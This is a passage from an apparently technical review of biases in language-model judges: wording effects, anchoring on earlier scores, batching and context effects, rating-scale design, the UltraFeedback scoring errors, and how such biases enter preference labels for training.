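An unsteady judge can look robust on this measure, because the excess disagreement is the square of the shift in probability. If rewording moves the chance of picking A from 100% to 0%, the excess is 100 points. If it moves the chance from 60% to 40%, the excess is only four. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness (software that handles the calls for the model) instead of calling it directly, its self-agreement on preferences fell from 96.5% to 88.1%. The measured effect of rewording also fell, from 8.1 points to 1.2, although the judge had not become steadier.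 The researchers therefore disregard results from judges whose self-agreement is below 90%.

The main weakness of JudgeSense is that nobody independently checked whether the paired instructions mean the same thing. Automated checks confirmed that both instructions in a pair request the same set of answers and that neither reverses the question. Some pairs also differ in where they place the material in the prompt, so layout may account for part of the effect.

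Yagubyan tested two instructions on ten questions, with two OpenAI judges and 20 trials per instruction. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. Noise probably doesn't explain all of these changes, because in the main experiment the majority verdict from 20 trials matched the majority verdict from 50 about 97% of the time. But with only 20 pairs, the true rate of changed verdicts could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The second instruction also told the judge to work step by step, so the two instructions differed in more than wording.

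### Asking the judge what the instruction means

Survey designers often pretest their questions on a few people before the real survey. In a cognitive interview, they ask people to think aloud or to explain the question in their own words. This can reveal serious misreadings. Kalton and Schuman describe research in which almost everybody misinterpreted a question about the proportion of their evening viewing that went on news programmes. Only one of the 246 respondents knew how to work out a proportion. A check on the 1966 census of England and Wales found that one householder in six had reported the wrong number of rooms, mainly because people ignored the official definition of a room and used their own.

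A judge model could apply its own idea of "helpful" instead of the definition in the instruction. A developer can ask the model what the word means there, or which criterion should take priority when two conflict. Asking takes little effort and may expose an ambiguity. But the answer is weak evidence of how the model will judge, because it responds to a different prompt and later verdicts need not match it.

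The explanations that come with verdicts have a similar weakness. In Yorke's default setup, GPT-4.1 explained every verdict, including those that changed on an identical rerun. The instruction also required it to identify and correct mistakes, but in one of the earlier runs it gave a decisive win to a program that failed all three examples in the prompt over one that passed them all.

A developer can learn more from pairs in which the possible readings of the instruction favour different answers. If accuracy is supposed to come first, the developer can pair a curt, correct answer with a courteous one that contains an error, and see which one the model prefers. The model's account of the instruction can help the developer decide which pairs to build.

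A developer can also pretest several wordings against human verdicts and keep the one that agrees best, but its measured agreement will usually be too high. Suppose ten wordings all agree with people 80% of the time. On 200 pairs, each measured rate has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the best of the ten will score about 84%. The overestimate is smaller if the developer tests all ten on the same pairs, because the wordings then share some of their error. Testing the chosen wording on new pairs gives a fair estimate.

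### Drawing the wording at random

Another remedy is to spread the labels over several wordings. Suppose the wording shifts some percentage of interest, such as how often the longer answer wins, and that the shifts vary between wordings with a standard deviation of *s*. Let σ be the random error of a single label. With *N* labels spread evenly over *K* independently chosen wordings, the expected squared error is

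$$\frac{s^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

If *s* is four points and there are 10,000 labels, using a single wording gives a typical error of about four points, nearly all of it from the wording. Dividing the same labels among sixteen wordings reduces the error to about 1.1 points.

The formula covers only the shifts that differ between wordings. If all sixteen wordings make the judge favour longer answers by five points, the combined labels will favour them by five points too. Wordings written by the same author or language model are especially likely to share a bias.

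*Constitutional AI* is an early example of this method. Bai and colleagues used 16 principles to label pairs, then trained the reward model on all the labels. They call this "ensembling", although they didn't combine several verdicts on the same pair. In a separate stage, in which the model revised its own answers, they found that using more principles didn't significantly change harmlessness scores.

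Their principles also differed in content (some discouraged the judge from choosing accusatory responses, for example), so any benefit may have come from mixing criteria rather than wordings. Mixing criteria can be sensible, but the developer should choose the proportions. If ten of 16 principles cover harm in general and one covers illegal advice, drawing a principle at random gives general harm ten times the weight of illegal advice.

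Using one random wording per pair requires no extra calls. Using several per pair takes more calls but shows which labels depend on the wording, and the developer can send those pairs to human readers or give them soft labels. Saving the wording with each label is useful in either case, because random assignment makes the dataset a split-ballot experiment. With 10,000 labels per wording, if the longer answer wins three percentage points more often under one wording than another, the difference is more than four standard errors.

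## Do earlier scores and earlier questions pull later judgments?

A judge keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an earlier judgment can affect a later one only if both are in the same prompt. This happens often. When a model revises its answer until a judge accepts it, the judge's prompt may include the previous draft's score. Developers also save money by asking a judge to rate several qualities, or dozens of answers, in one call. The earlier material changes almost no verdicts on easy tasks but more than a tenth of them on some ambiguous ones. Leaving it out is the most reliable remedy, although some kinds of earlier material help the judge.

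### Anchoring, assimilation and contrast

In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%. This is anchoring, the pull of an earlier number or verdict on a later judgment. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number and adjust too little.

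Psychologists measure the strength of the pull by dividing the difference between the typical answers by the difference between the anchors. For the wheel, this is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. A person who ignored the anchor would score 0, and one who repeated it would score 1. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual human figure as 0.4 to 0.6.

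Survey researchers worry more about earlier questions than about irrelevant numbers. A context effect can move a later answer towards the earlier material (assimilation) or away from it (contrast). For example, a teacher who has just read a brilliant essay may mark an average one more harshly (contrast), or more kindly because they are still in a generous mood (assimilation).

### A low score from an earlier round

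Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether a previous score affects a judge's score. They used 20 fixed texts of moderate to good quality, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight judges scored each text from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptance. The first version of the prompt had no information about earlier rounds, and the second told the judge that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and a prior score drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99. Each judge scored each text 100 times with each prompt at each of four sampling settings. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

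The table compares the prompt with a prior score to the prompt with no information about earlier rounds.

| Judge | Change in score | Change in share accepted (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
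| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For seven of the eight judges, the 95% interval for the change in score is entirely below zero, though for two of them the change is tiny. Claude's average is uncertain, with an interval from −1.14 to −0.25, because the effect varied a lot between texts and there were only 20 of them. Scores fell by about 0.3 points on average for summaries, factual answers and creative writing, but by only 0.05 for code reviews.

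A shift like this can bias preference labels if only one of the two answers comes with a prior score. Suppose a developer scores first drafts and revisions separately, and includes the earlier round's score only with the revisions. If a draft and its revision are equally good, GPT-4.1 would score the revision 0.41 points lower on average, and a policy trained on the labels would learn to avoid whatever revisions have in common. If both answers came with the same prior score, most of the shift would cancel.

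### The number or its presence?

Kapetanovic and colleagues looked more closely at how GPT-4.1 judged one piece of creative writing. The model gave an average score of 5.00 with no information about earlier rounds, 4.80 when told of a revision, and 4.36 when shown a prior score. Adding the prior score raised the probability that its own score would begin with a 4 from 7% to almost 100%. The effect was practically the same whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9, which the researchers call a threshold-like pattern. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of this pattern, and the two larger Llama models hardly reacted.

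The pattern does not hold even for all of GPT-4.1's verdicts. On a summary about relativity, its score rose by 0.27 for every extra point of prior score, which looks much more like the result of the wheel-of-fortune experiment. If that relationship is a straight line, a prior score of 1.0 lowered the verdict by about 0.8 points and one of 3.9 lowered it by only 0.05.

The design also can't isolate the effect of the prior score, because the prompt that includes it also has an attempt number and a different layout from the revision-only prompt. Either difference could have lowered the scores. To separate these effects, a researcher would need an otherwise identical prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the prior score. All the prior scores were also below the acceptance threshold, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high one would raise later scores.

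Huang and colleagues tested irrelevant numbers, though on factual estimates rather than judgments. They put a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before some questions. Before others, they asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given figure, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. The irrelevant numbers clearly moved the answers of two reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, on 5% and 15% of questions respectively, while the higher-or-lower figures did so on about a third. The comparison is rough because the criteria for the two kinds of question differed, but it suggests that these models are influenced mainly by numbers that seem relevant to the question.

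More capable models were generally less affected in these tests, but *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that hints consistently biased stronger models. Its hints took the form of facts and expert opinions, which a capable model has more reason to use. A prior score in a judging prompt also looks relevant.

### Checking earlier labels

The same problem arises when a developer asks one model to check another's labels. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 222 messages that an older model had miscategorized in a system that checks messaging campaigns for rule compliance. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when it saw no information about the earlier round and 23.0% when the prompt mentioned a revision, but only 11.3% when it also saw the earlier, wrong label.

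They then showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label for each of 219 messages that the older model had labelled correctly, choosing it at random from the other two categories. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and the share of verdicts matching the planted label rose by 7.3 percentage points, nearly as much as accuracy fell. If an attempt number or a new layout had caused the drop, only about half of the extra errors should have matched the planted label, because it was chosen at random from two wrong ones. So the label itself probably caused most of the drop in this test. For a preference pair, the corresponding cue would be a statement that the judge had earlier chosen the other answer.

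### Telling the judge to ignore it

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two instructions on the summary about relativity. In one, they required GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion step by step before scoring. In the other, they warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. The prior score lowered the verdict by 0.43 points with neither instruction, 0.63 points with step-by-step analysis and 0.46 points with the warning.

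The warning only stopped the verdict from rising and falling with the prior score. GPT-4.1 still scored the summary almost half a point lower, so a developer who tested only whether higher prior scores led to higher verdicts would wrongly conclude that the warning had worked.

The warning worked better on categories. With it, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 messages was 74.4% whether or not a label was planted, and 4.3% of its correct verdicts changed to the planted label, compared with 10.2% without the warning. The warning worked less well on the older model's real mistakes. GPT-4.1 corrected 29.7% of them with the warning alone, but 22.5% when it also saw the earlier label. Step-by-step analysis again gave no clear protection. These tests used only one summary and one set of messages, so they can't establish which instruction is better in general, but they do show that a developer can't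 assume either works.

### When an anchor helps

Developers sometimes put a score in the prompt on purpose. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) showed judges an answer to a different prompt, along with the score it had received, to give them a reference point for the 1-to-10 scale. The judge then scored four answers separately, and its judgment counted as right only if the correct answer scored higher than the other three. Reference answers inside scoring rubrics give judges a similar reference point.

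Lail and Markham tested GPT-5.4 as a judge on 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2. It was right 71.7% of the time without a scored example, 72.4% with a good answer as the example, and 73.8% with a bad one. An example from another category worked as well as one from the same category, which suggests that the judge learned about the scale rather than the task. The benefit disappeared when they averaged eight scores per answer. Accuracy was then 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with a bad one. Averaging costs more than a single call, but adding one sentence on what to look for in each category raised single-call accuracy by 3 points at almost no cost, so a scored example isn't the obvious first choice.

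The example is much safer than the random prior score for two reasons. It is openly about a different answer, so its score isn't evidence about the answer being judged. The same example also precedes all four answers, so a shift that affects them equally doesn't change which one scores highest. A developer who gave each answer a different example would lose this second protection.

A genuine earlier score of the same answer is a harder case because it contains information, so a judge that gives it some weight could become more accurate. But the developer can get the same benefit by averaging two independent scores. If the judge instead sees the first score and moves its own halfway towards it, the gap between the two scores is halved, and the judge looks more consistent than it is. If the developer then averages the two scores, an error in the first counts three times as much as a new error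 in the second.

### Several qualities in one call

When people rate several qualities of the same thing, their general impression of it tends to influence all the ratings. Edward Thorndike described this halo effect in 1920. A reader who likes an essay's style may also give it a high mark for accuracy.

Language models can show a similar effect when they rate several qualities in one reply. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 score summaries for coherence and then for consistency with the source. The two scores had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts. These qualities should not be nearly interchangeable, though a high correlation doesn't prove a halo effect, since good summaries may be good in several ways. GPT-3.5 also agreed slightly less with experts on coherence when it scored coherence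 after other qualities.

A larger and more recent test suggests that the halo is no worse in LLM judges than in people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how far 12 judges' marks for different aspects of an essay moved together after allowing for the essay's overall quality. In the planned comparison, which used different essays for judges and people, the judges appeared to have the larger halo. When Sunkavalli repeated the comparison on the same essays and traits, no judge had a larger halo than the more halo-prone of the two trained human raters. He considers the question unresolved because the size of the measured halo depends heavily on how it is calculated.

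Asking for each score in a separate call reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheaper judges. Separate calls can't remove an attribute bias, though, because a judge that favors long answers may still give a long answer extra credit for accuracy in one call and for clarity in the next.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that rubric verdicts were more accurate when each criterion was checked in a separate call. They had two judges check medical and scientific answers. Checking all the criteria at once lowered agreement with three stronger models in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, more likely to say that an answer met a criterion, especially for criteria in the early and middle parts of the rubric.

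The effect on training was less clear. Policies trained with the all-at-once verdicts scored higher in 6 of 16 comparisons and lower in 10. Even if the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce 6 or fewer higher scores 23% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) mainly used separate judgments, following earlier work that recommends them because of halo effects. Its main conclusions about which judges to use were the same when the judges read whole rubrics.

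A judge's explanation may also anchor its verdict. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the trained policy usually did best when the judge gave its verdict before explaining it. They suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. But Lee and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict improved agreement with people, so the best order probably depends on the judge.

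### Many answers in one prompt

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, asked whether a verdict on one item depends on the other items in the prompt. Five open-weight models spotted harmful comments, graded short school answers and rated reviews from one to five stars. They judged 2,000 items per task, both one at a time and in random batches of 25.

Putting the same items in new random batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions about harm and school answers. This was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than the share changed by trivial edits to the prompt, such as renaming the items. In one case, Qwen3-4B marked a student's answer as correct when it was alone, partly correct in two batches and correct in a third. Larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions. Only 3% to 4% of decisions changed on the much easier task of judging whether a review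 had at least four stars.

An ordinary accuracy check would miss most of this, because the changes went in both directions. A standard measure of accuracy moved by at most 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. Xie and Alanwar also explain why small shifts in a judge's underlying score can change so many decisions. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution, the cutoff is in the middle, and the other items in the prompt account for a share *D* of the variation in scores. Then

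$$P(\text{decision changes}) = \frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi}$$

If the other items in a batch account for 1% of the variation, 4.5% of decisions change between batches, and if they account for 10%, 14.4% change. Many items are close to the cutoff, so even a small shift can change the decision.

A judge can also lean away from its previous verdict. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three judges accept or reject 30 research proposals one after another, in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. This is a contrast effect. Economists have found a similar one in asylum judges and loan officers, who tend to avoid long runs of the same decision.

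Part of the gap could arise because, once a judge has accepted a good proposal, the remaining ones are slightly worse on average. With 30 proposals, this could account for at most 3.4 of the 6.4 points. The effect also remained for all three judges in a statistical model that controlled for the quality of each proposal.

Later judgments can also move toward earlier ones, an effect called assimilation. *AMEL* (2026) put a history of earlier verdicts before each test item, 90% "yes" in one condition and 90% "no" in another. Judgments shifted toward the majority verdict, but the shift was no larger after 50 verdicts than after five. Deleting all but the last few verdicts would therefore do little to reduce the shift.

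### Keeping judgments apart

Survey designers can't make people forget earlier questions, so they randomise the order of questions to spread context effects evenly. Randomising the order within a batch does the same for a model judge, but each label still depends on the particular order used. Xie and Alanwar had models judge every batch in nine orders and took the majority verdict. This still left 52% to 60% of the changes in verdicts between batches, partly because the same items stayed together in every order.

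To find the best item in a list, Li and Ding recommend a more systematic arrangement called a Williams square, in which each item appears equally often in every position and equally often directly after every other item. But even a balanced order can mislead when the aim is to compare two groups of items. Suppose the two items in group A both have log-odds of acceptance of 1, while those in group B have 0 and 2. The groups have the same average log-odds, but the judge accepts 73% of group A and 69% of group B. If the other items make the judge stricter and lower all the log-odds by 2, it accepts 27% of group A and 31% of group B. The ranking has reversed, and more calls to the judge would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Li and Ding therefore fit a model that estimates item quality and the effect of context together.

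In a batch, both the model's earlier verdicts and the neighbouring texts affect its decisions, so removing the verdicts alone isn't enough to prevent this influence. When Xie and Alanwar kept the texts but replaced the earlier verdicts with those from another batch, 7% to 23% of decisions changed. When they kept the verdicts and replaced the texts, 9% to 26% changed. In a revision loop, by contrast, the developer can leave out the old score, which Kapetanovic and colleagues consider the most direct safeguard.

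The surest way to prevent these effects is to use a fresh prompt for each judgment, or one pair per prompt for preference labels. The two answers in a pair still influence each other, as a comparison requires. None of these batching experiments used preference pairs, but close pairs seem more likely to behave like the ambiguous school answers than like the star ratings.

Judging each item in a fresh prompt keeps other items from influencing the verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong. Xie and Alanwar compared the verdict on each item alone with the majority verdict from fifteen random batches. The two verdicts differed on 8% to 18% of decisions, and in four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority verdict was right more often when they differed. Other items may help the judge by showing the range of quality. To get that benefit while keeping the context the same for every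 answer, a developer can put the same few reference examples in every prompt.

Separate prompts repeat the instructions each time, but many providers charge much less for text that they have already processed and stored. If the instructions have *S* tokens, each item has *L*, and stored tokens cost a fraction *c* of the normal price, the input cost per item is

$$cS + L \ \text{ (one item per prompt)}, \qquad \frac{S}{k} + L \ \text{ (batches of } k \text{, nothing stored)}$$

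If the instructions take 2,000 tokens, each item takes 500, and stored tokens are a tenth of the usual price, a separate prompt for each item costs as much as 700 ordinary tokens per item. The equivalent figure is 580 in a batch of 25, and 2,500 for separate prompts without storage. Storage saves money only if the instructions come before the item, because providers can only reuse text from the start of a prompt.

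## Does the rating scale change the score?

Giving each answer its own prompt keeps out other material, but the judge still has to rate the answer on a scale the developer chose. In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues gave people rating scales with the same words at the ends but different numbers. People chose the lower half less often when the scale ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10. On a question about how successful someone has been, for example, 0 suggests a lack of success, while −5 suggests failure.

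The rating scale also affects the scores that language models give. It affects a preference label only if it changes which of two answers scores higher, or whether they tie.

### Sixteen scales for the same texts

In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, score news sentences for political leaning, film reviews for sentiment and online comments for toxicity. Each model used 16 scales, which had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, were either centred on zero or had no negative numbers, and allowed either decimals or whole numbers only. Jo and colleagues converted every score to a range from 0 to 1, then compared scales that differed in only one respect.

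Changing one feature of the scale moved scores by about a tenth of the range on average. It also moved 18% to 20% of texts into a different third of the range (low, middle or high). This share was 8% to 10% for sentiment, 13% to 15% for political leaning and 29% to 40% for toxicity, depending on the feature.

Negative numbers had the largest effect on toxicity ratings. On scales that allowed decimals, models put 47% to 52% of comments in the top third when the scale was centred on zero, but only 12% to 22% when it had no negative numbers. The models seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic" and made little use of the numbers below it. When scores are converted to a range from 0 to 1, a 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 becomes 0.2, but a +2 on a scale from −5 to +5 becomes 0.7. People in the 1991 experiment also avoided the lower half of a scale with negative numbers. Jo and colleagues recommend starting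 at the lowest number, with no negative values, when a quality can only be absent or present to some degree.

Some of the other changes come from rounding. If a judge's unrounded scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it rounded each to the nearest point on the scale, replacing decimals with a three-point scale would move scores by 0.125 on average and put 17% of texts in a different third of the range. Jo and colleagues measured a shift of 0.146 for this change, so rounding could explain most of it. On a 21-point scale, rounding would move scores by only about 0.01 and put 2% of texts in a different third, but the measured shift was 0.078 and at least 18% of texts changed thirds. Noise could account for part of what rounding doesn't explain, because the models ran with sampling on and the measure doesn't subtract the changes that a rerun on the same scale would produce. Noise can't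 explain the toxicity result, because those changes went mostly in one direction.

Detailed scoring criteria made almost no difference to any of this, and the highest reasoning effort reduced category changes by at most 2.6 percentage points on average. Criteria should have helped if the models had been unsure what toxicity meant, so the difficulty seems to lie in the last of the four steps of answering, where the model turns its view into a number. But the models scored texts one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how often a new scale would change which of two answers wins.

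### Is there a best scale?

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. Kapetanovic and colleagues used a 0–5 scale in their experiment on prior scores because earlier work had reported the best human agreement for it.

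This is thin evidence for a general rule. The 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench questions, although each of the six benchmarks supplied only 25 items. The people and the models changed scales together, so either group could have caused the weak result for 0–10. The six women were as consistent with one another on 0–10 as on 0–5 (0.932 and 0.933), while the six men's consistency fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10. The models were slightly more consistent with one another on 0–10 than on the other scales. A few men's ratings may therefore explain much of the difference. Raters could also use decimals on every scale, so the results don't show whether the six whole numbers from 0 to 5 are enough.

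Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept a five-point scale and changed how the prompt presented it. Their standard prompt describes what earns each score, from 1 up to 5. Listing the descriptions from 5 down to 1 changed 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores on 2,780 answers, and 46.2% of the much smaller Qwen3 8B's scores. Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed 18.2% of GPT-4o's scores, and Roman numerals changed 16.5%. Most changes were by one point. Some were probably noise, as in Yorke's reruns of GPT-4.1, and each version was compared with only one baseline run.

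Agreement with human scores changed much less. GPT-4o's correlation with them was 0.567 with the standard prompt and between 0.563 and 0.595 with the other orders and symbols. Of the four alternatives, random order gave the highest correlation on these answers and letter grades gave the lowest, although Li, Dou and colleagues advise against random order and suggest trying letter grades or a descending order. A developer would have to test each format on the judge they plan to use.

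Adding a reference answer worth full marks changed 45.5% of GPT-4o's scores and generally improved agreement with people. This is a different kind of change because it gives the judge information about what a good answer contains. References with scores from 1 to 4 were riskier, because three of the five judges tended to give new answers a score similar to the reference's.

### How a scale creates ties

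A judge's scores can change a lot without its view of the answers changing. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a standard model from educational testing to separate the two. The judge forms a somewhat noisy impression of an answer whose quality is θ, and gives a score of at least *k* if the impression is above a cut point $\beta_k$:

$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)}}$$

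A larger α means less noise in the impression. A new prompt can move the cut points without changing θ, which makes the judge stricter or more lenient. In Sunkavalli's tests on essays, switching between a rubric with separate marks for each aspect and one with a single overall mark changed judges' severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. Some judges became stricter and others more lenient.

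The cut points also determine which pairs of answers tie. Suppose a judge's impressions run from 0 to 1, with no noise and evenly spaced cut points:

| Answer | Impression | Score out of 5 | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 0.66 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0.58 | 3 | 6 |

A and B tie on the five-point scale, which produces no preference label, but A wins on the ten-point scale. B beats C on both scales, although B and C are as far apart as A and B. In general, if two impressions differ by *d* and each score covers a band of width *w*, where *w* > *d*, the chance of a tie is 1 − *d*/*w*, averaged over all positions of the pair. For a gap of 0.08, that chance is 60% on the five-point scale and 20% on the ten-point scale.

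Developers often require a minimum gap between scores to avoid training on doubtful pairs. If the minimum is two points, the ten-point scores produce one label, A over C, and the five-point scores produce none. The same rule therefore selects different training data on different scales. Raising the minimum also removes more of the close pairs, as does discarding inconsistent verdicts.

A finer scale helps only if the judge uses the extra points. DeepSeek-V3 gave the top score to more than half of the answers in Li, Dou and colleagues' standard setup. Jo and colleagues found that scores clustered on midpoints and whole numbers even when the models could use decimals.

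### The wrong tens in UltraFeedback

Simple errors in the data can also produce wrong labels when scores are converted to labels. UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset, contains GPT-4's ratings of four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. Each answer has separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, a written critique, and an overall score. The developers of the chat model Zephyr used the overall score to select the preferred answers.

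Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, sorted the preferred answers by overall score and read some of the highest-scoring ones. Many were bad. GPT-4's critiques of them were highly negative, but the recorded score was very high, in most cases 10. By the time Argilla published its account, it had narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples. Someone had to compare the scores with the text to find these errors, because checking that every score was within the allowed range or looking at the average would not have exposed them.

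Argilla replaced the overall score with the average of the separate ratings, and the preferred answer changed for about half of the prompts. Most of these changes must have come from the new ranking rule, because the 2,000 faulty scores would affect only about 3% of the prompts even if each were in a different prompt. Argilla trained a model called Notus on the new pairs, and it beat Zephyr on a chat benchmark, but the company left open whether the averaged ratings would also beat a corrected overall score.

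Any rule for combining ratings into a single label also sets how much each quality counts against the others. *Helpful or Safe?* describes this problem in UltraFeedback, where a single label has to favor one answer even when the more helpful answer is the less safe one. An average with equal weights also sets this trade-off, whether or not the developer intended it.

### Averaging over the possible scores

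Two answers may receive the same score even when the judge assigns different probabilities to the possible scores. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and answer B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both. Weighting each score by its probability, as Lee and colleagues did, gives 7.4 for A and 6.6 for B.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the average of a judge's verdict distribution with its most likely verdict, using four judges and two benchmarks. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 9, without writing an explanation, averaging raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

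Nearly all of the improvement came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs, and the averages picked the right answer in 72% of those. Since a tie counts as half right, this raised accuracy by 22 points on the tied pairs and by about 3.7 points overall, out of a total gain of 4.0. Widening the scale to 99 points was no substitute for averaging. It raised the share of ties between the most likely scores from 17% to 20%, probably because the model kept choosing the same round numbers.

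Averaging helps less when the judge writes an explanation before scoring, because the explanation largely determines the score. When GPT-4o explained first, the spread of its possible scores shrank by more than half, and the gain from averaging fell to 2.3 points. Many current models reason before they answer, and some providers don't reveal the probability of each score. In these cases, a developer can sample several complete judgments and average the scores, as Lail and Markham did.

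### Scoring each answer or comparing two

Direct comparison avoids the rating scale, but the order of the answers can affect the result. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o reached 90.5% on RewardBench when it compared the answers in both orders and 88.0% when it scored them separately. Llama 3.1 8B did worse at comparing, reaching 74.2% at best, than at scoring separately, where it reached 79.3%. The researchers think a judge has to be fairly capable to make use of a second answer in the prompt. Both models are now old, so the results are a better guide to cheap judges than to the strongest ones.

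Offering finer verdicts in a comparison did not improve accuracy. Llama's accuracy fell from 74.2% with two options to 73.2% when it could also call a tie, and to 70.0% when it could also say that one answer was much better. However, every pair in RewardBench has a preferred answer, so the test does not measure how well a model recognises real ties.

Scoring takes fewer calls than pairwise comparison when each prompt has several answers. With four answers, scoring takes four calls, while comparing all six pairs in both orders takes twelve. Scores also can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

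Rating answers and comparing them in pairs can give different labels even when the same people do both. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students rate answers from 1 to 5 and, at another time, choose between the same answers in pairs. The preference implied by a student's two ratings matched the same student's direct choice in 60% of cases. In another 28%, one method gave a preference and the other gave none, and in 12% the two methods favoured opposite answers. Some of this disagreement is presumably noise, but the design can't separate noise from real differences between the methods because nobody did the same task twice. Different students agreed with one another about equally well under both methods, so the experiment doesn't support the common belief that comparisons give more reliable human data than ratings.

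### Finding out how a judge uses the scale

Survey researchers can measure how each person uses a scale with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people that every respondent rates along with themselves. The method is unrelated to anchoring bias, in which earlier scores influence later ones. If two respondents rate the same imaginary person's health as 2 and 4, they are using the scale differently, and the researcher can adjust their ratings of their own health to account for this. Gary King and colleagues made the case for the method in 2004. They applied it to a survey in which people in China reported having more say in their government than people in Mexico did, and adjusting for the vignettes reversed the ranking.

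For a judge, the vignettes would be fixed example answers of known quality. Suppose two judges both give a new answer a 4. Judge X gives the weak example a 3 and the good one a 5, so the new answer falls between them. Judge Y gives the examples a 1 and a 3, so its 4 puts the new answer above the good example. The judge rates the examples in separate calls, so they can't influence its other scores, unlike the scored example that Lail and Markham put in the prompt.

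The adjustment assumes that all the raters understand the examples in the same way, and that each applies the same standards to the examples as to everything else. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) comes close to using vignettes on language models, and its results show how the second assumption can fail. Its judges rated answers already known to be right or wrong, to establish what their scores from 1 to 5 meant. Without the correct answer in the prompt, they gave the right answers 3.91 on average and the wrong ones 2.32. With it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. The main analysis used the second set of ratings to define the scale because they separated right from wrong much better. But the judges rated the experimental answers without seeing the correct one, so they may have used the scale differently for those.

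Vignettes add little when one judge scores both answers in a pair with the same prompt, since its strictness affects both scores. They are more useful when the scores come from different judges, prompts, or versions of one model. In Sunkavalli's study, upgrading a judge to a newer model from the same family shifted its scores for Brazilian exam essays by up to 13% of the scale. If a developer scored some answers before such an upgrade and others after it, the labels would partly reflect which version did the scoring. Rescoring a few dozen fixed examples after each upgrade would reveal the shift. The examples have to cover the whole range of quality, because no adjustment can separate a fair answer from an excellent one if the judge gives both a 5.

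## What do biased labels do to the policy trained on them?

A preference label doesn't usually record the answer order, question wording or rating scale used to produce it, so these can affect training only by changing which answers win. If a bias affects answers regardless of their content, it mostly slows training down. If it favours answers with a particular feature, the policy learns to favour that feature too, sometimes more strongly than the judge did. Researchers have traced a preference for length from the labels to the trained policy. Answer order is one of the most thoroughly documented biases, but experiments on it mostly don't test its effect on the trained policy.

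### Order effects weaken the signal

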